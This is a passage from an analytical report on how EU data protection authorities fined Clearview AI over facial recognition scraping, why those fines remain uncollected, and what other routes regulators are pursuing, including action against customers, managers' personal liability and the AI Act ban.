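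The CNIL sent its own questionnaire about two months after that order and got only a partial reply. Its decision mentions no comparable threat. But answering questions took Clearview little effort, and in 2020 it was still replying to regulators. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, lists the Hamburg episode as a €10,000 fine. This appears to be a mistake, because the Hamburg authority reported only the threat.

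Hamburg is a useful comparison with France because Clearview argued its case there. It said that monitoring means observing someone over time, whereas its search gives a snapshot of photographs on the internet. In a letter of January 2021, the HmbBfDI (2021) replied that Marx's search results included both an archived and an updated entry for a photograph from 2012, so Clearview was evidently keeping sources over time. The photograph also showed him as a student, which the authority counted as behaviour. Two entries for one stock photograph are weak evidence of monitoring. The authority also made a broader and stronger argument, close to the CNIL's later reasoning, that Clearview stores material so that it can produce a profile of someone at any time.

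The Hamburg authority also applied Article 9, the rule on biometric data that the CNIL left out of its findings. It accepted that people who deliberately make a profile picture public may have "manifestly" published the photograph. But Clearview computes the biometric template afterwards, and the authority held that Clearview needs their consent to do so. Privacy International had hoped the CNIL would rule this way.

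The authority's remedy was much narrower than its reasoning. It asked Clearview to delete Marx's template by 12 February 2021, but not his photographs or anyone else's data. This was a preliminary view, according to noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021).

The EDPB republished the other four authorities' notices of their decisions: an Italian notice (March 2022), *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022), *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) and *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

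| Authority | Date | Fine | Orders | Main differences from France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 27 January 2021 (preliminary) | None | Delete one complainant's template | Applied Article 9; covered one person |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Italy, erase it, appoint an EU representative | Applied Article 9; also found that Clearview had failed to inform people and kept data too long |
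| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Greece, delete it, answer the complainant's access request | Applied Article 9; also found a failure to inform people |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Erase one complainant's data, appoint an EU representative | Applied Article 9; covered one person |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million | Applied Article 9; also found a failure to inform people; capped the penalties |

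All five authorities went further than the CNIL on biometric data. All but Hamburg also faulted Clearview for having no representative in the EU, which Article 27 requires of most non-EU companies covered by the GDPR. These findings did not lead to higher fines in Italy and Greece, probably because €20 million was already the maximum for a company of Clearview's size.

The Dutch fine of €30.5 million exceeds that ceiling. The Dutch authority called it a "total amount", which suggests that it added up separate fines for different breaches, whereas the CNIL set a single sum. The Dutch authority was also dealing with a company that had already ignored several regulators. According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the authority took Clearview's decision to continue despite the earlier sanctions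 as a sign of intent.

The agreement among so many authorities is less significant than it seems, because they shared information and Clearview contested little of it. The Austrian authority, like the CNIL, weighed the complainant's privacy against "purely commercial interests". The Dutch authority also considered Clearview's business interests. Neither decision's summary mentions the police's interest in solving crimes.

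The four fines in the EU add up to €90.5 million, and the French penalty for ignoring the injunction brings the total to €95.7 million. Solomon and noyb round this fairly to roughly €100 million, although Solomon includes Austria among the countries that imposed it. The Dutch penalties, if Clearview incurred them in full, would bring the total to €100.8 million. Vlačihová's Czech article on the company, *60 miliard tváří*, gives €107 million including the British fine, but adding that fine to the €95.7 million gives only about €105 million.

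### Why nobody has collected the money

Large GDPR fines often go unpaid for years while companies fight them in court. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that the Irish regulator had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. In Ireland, however, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it.

According to noyb, Clearview challenged none of the EU decisions against it and appealed only in the UK. In the Netherlands, it can no longer appeal the fine because it did not object to the decision, as the Dutch authority explained in Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

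The main obstacle is that Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU. In Greece, the tax authority would normally collect such a fine. The Greek data protection authority told Solomon that it could not even register the fine for collection, because the company has no economic activity in Europe. It added that the other authorities had the same problem and that it was consulting them.

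Clearview had no representative in the EU, which made it difficult for the authorities even to deliver their decisions. A representative would have given them an address for letters, though not any assets to seize. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, a consular document recorded that delivery had failed because no representative of the company had come to receive the decision. Italy also tried its consulate in New York and got no reply. The Italian state's lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm.

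Failed delivery probably does not explain the unpaid French fine. Someone signed for the CNIL's summons in September 2022, and the restricted committee could impose the later penalty only if it considered that Clearview had received the injunction.

Even with a signed receipt, a European authority would still need an American court to make Clearview pay, and no treaty between the United States and EU countries provides for this. A 2021 study for the EDPB, which Solomon summarised, warned that GDPR fines may be unenforceable abroad. It classified them as public law decisions, which countries usually don't enforce for one another without a treaty. The study recommended formal agreements with foreign regulators and, for serious breaches, the kind of cooperation states use against cross-border crime.

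Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The British Upper Tribunal's ruling on jurisdiction makes it doubtful that the decision was unlawful, but he has been right so far that it is unenforceable.

According to Solomon, the CNIL has approached the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, but nothing public shows what the CNIL asked for or received. In 2025 Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the Italian authority, said that he was also working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that a US judge could then order the company to cooperate, as Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported.

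The FTC's help could solve the problem of delivery, but Italy would still be asking an American judge to enforce an Italian administrative fine, which is the problem the EDPB's study identified. Scorza regretted that there was no international convention to rely on. Politics may also be an obstacle, since the Trump administration has objected to European sanctions on American technology companies and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is one of Clearview's main customers.

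### Customers, directors and prosecutors

European authorities have much more power over Clearview's potential customers than over the company. In 2021, after a few Swedish police employees had searched for faces with Clearview without authorisation, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, announced in *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app* that it had fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered the police to train their staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview.

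A police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator, so this approach avoids the problem of collection, but it stops only the searches. The Swedish police also had to ensure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased the data they had uploaded, and they depended on the company to do so.

When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that using the company's services was illegal. The authority also warned that Dutch organisations that used them could face significant penalties. Clearview says it does not serve the Dutch market.

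Wolfsen also said that the authority would examine whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) described this as a next step if the fines proved uncollectable. The finding that Clearview had knowingly continued would help such a case. But a fine on a manager living in the United States would be hard to collect for the same reasons as a fine on the company, unless that person had property in Europe or wanted to travel there. The authority would also have to establish who was responsible when, since Hoan Ton-That was no longer chief executive by April 2025.

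The authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was pursuing the inquiry, but refused to release any documents about its dealings with Clearview, or even their file names. It has apparently not announced a result. It has also urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties and ways of enforcing EU fines outside the bloc.

Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states create penalties beyond the regulation's own fines, and Austria did so with a criminal provision, section 63 of its Data Protection Act. In October 2025 noyb used it to file a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that countries run cross-border criminal cases even for stolen bikes. If convicted, the managers could go to prison.

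The complaint could put more personal pressure on the managers than another fine on the company, but it is only a request for prosecutors to act. Prosecutors would have to prove that particular people committed a crime, whereas the Austrian data protection authority had only decided whether the company processed one man's data lawfully. EU-wide procedures would also do little against managers who stay in America, and noyb stressed the risk to them if they travel to Europe. No charges had become public by early December 2026.

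Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's ban describes Clearview's method almost exactly, and an authority applying it does not have to weigh interests as the GDPR requires. But the Act may be a weaker basis for action against Clearview than the GDPR. It applies to foreign companies mainly if they put a system on the EU market or if someone uses its output in the EU, whereas the GDPR's monitoring test depends on where the people in the photographs are. If Clearview really has no European customers, it can argue that the ban does not apply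 to it, even though it copies European faces. The ban is more useful against European companies that might build a similar database, and against Clearview if it returns to the European market. An authority that fined Clearview under the Act would still have to collect the money.

### Whether an unpaid fine has any effect

An official with knowledge of the Greek case told Solomon that the authority had never expected to receive the €20 million. It had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine to show how seriously it took the breaches, a strategy the official called "name and shame".

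There is good evidence that public shaming did not change how Clearview collects faces. Its database roughly tripled in the three years after the CNIL's fine, and the Dutch authority found in 2024 that the breaches were continuing.

The fines do not seem to have deterred similar businesses either. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, is thought to be registered in Belize and denies processing any biometric data. IrpiMedia, Solomon's Italian partner in the investigation, found other services that operate anonymously and take payment in cryptocurrency. No one can know how many companies decided against building such a database because of the fines, but those already in the business had found ways to avoid enforcement.

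The case for deterrence rests on the European market, in which Clearview once had some interest. The Swedish police used its software, and the company's defence in the Italian investigation referred to tests in support of a rollout, according to Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*. By 2025 Clearview said it had no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there could apparently reach its service only through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

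The investigations that began in 2020, the action against the Swedish police and the bad publicity are more likely than the fines to have driven Clearview out of the EU. Ton-That said in December 2021 that the company had no customers there, two months before Italy imposed the first of the large fines.

The fines may do more to keep Clearview from returning to Europe. If it opened an office in Paris or signed a contract with a European police force, it would create assets or payments that the authorities could try to seize, because it already owes €95.7 million. This is a serious deterrent for a company of Clearview's size. The deterrent matters because some European governments want similar tools. In 2024, Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police search faces in public databases like Clearview's, according to the Library of Congress.

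Clearview's absence from the European market only partly helps the people who complained. It makes their own country's police less likely to search for them, but their photographs can stay in the database, which American customers can still search.
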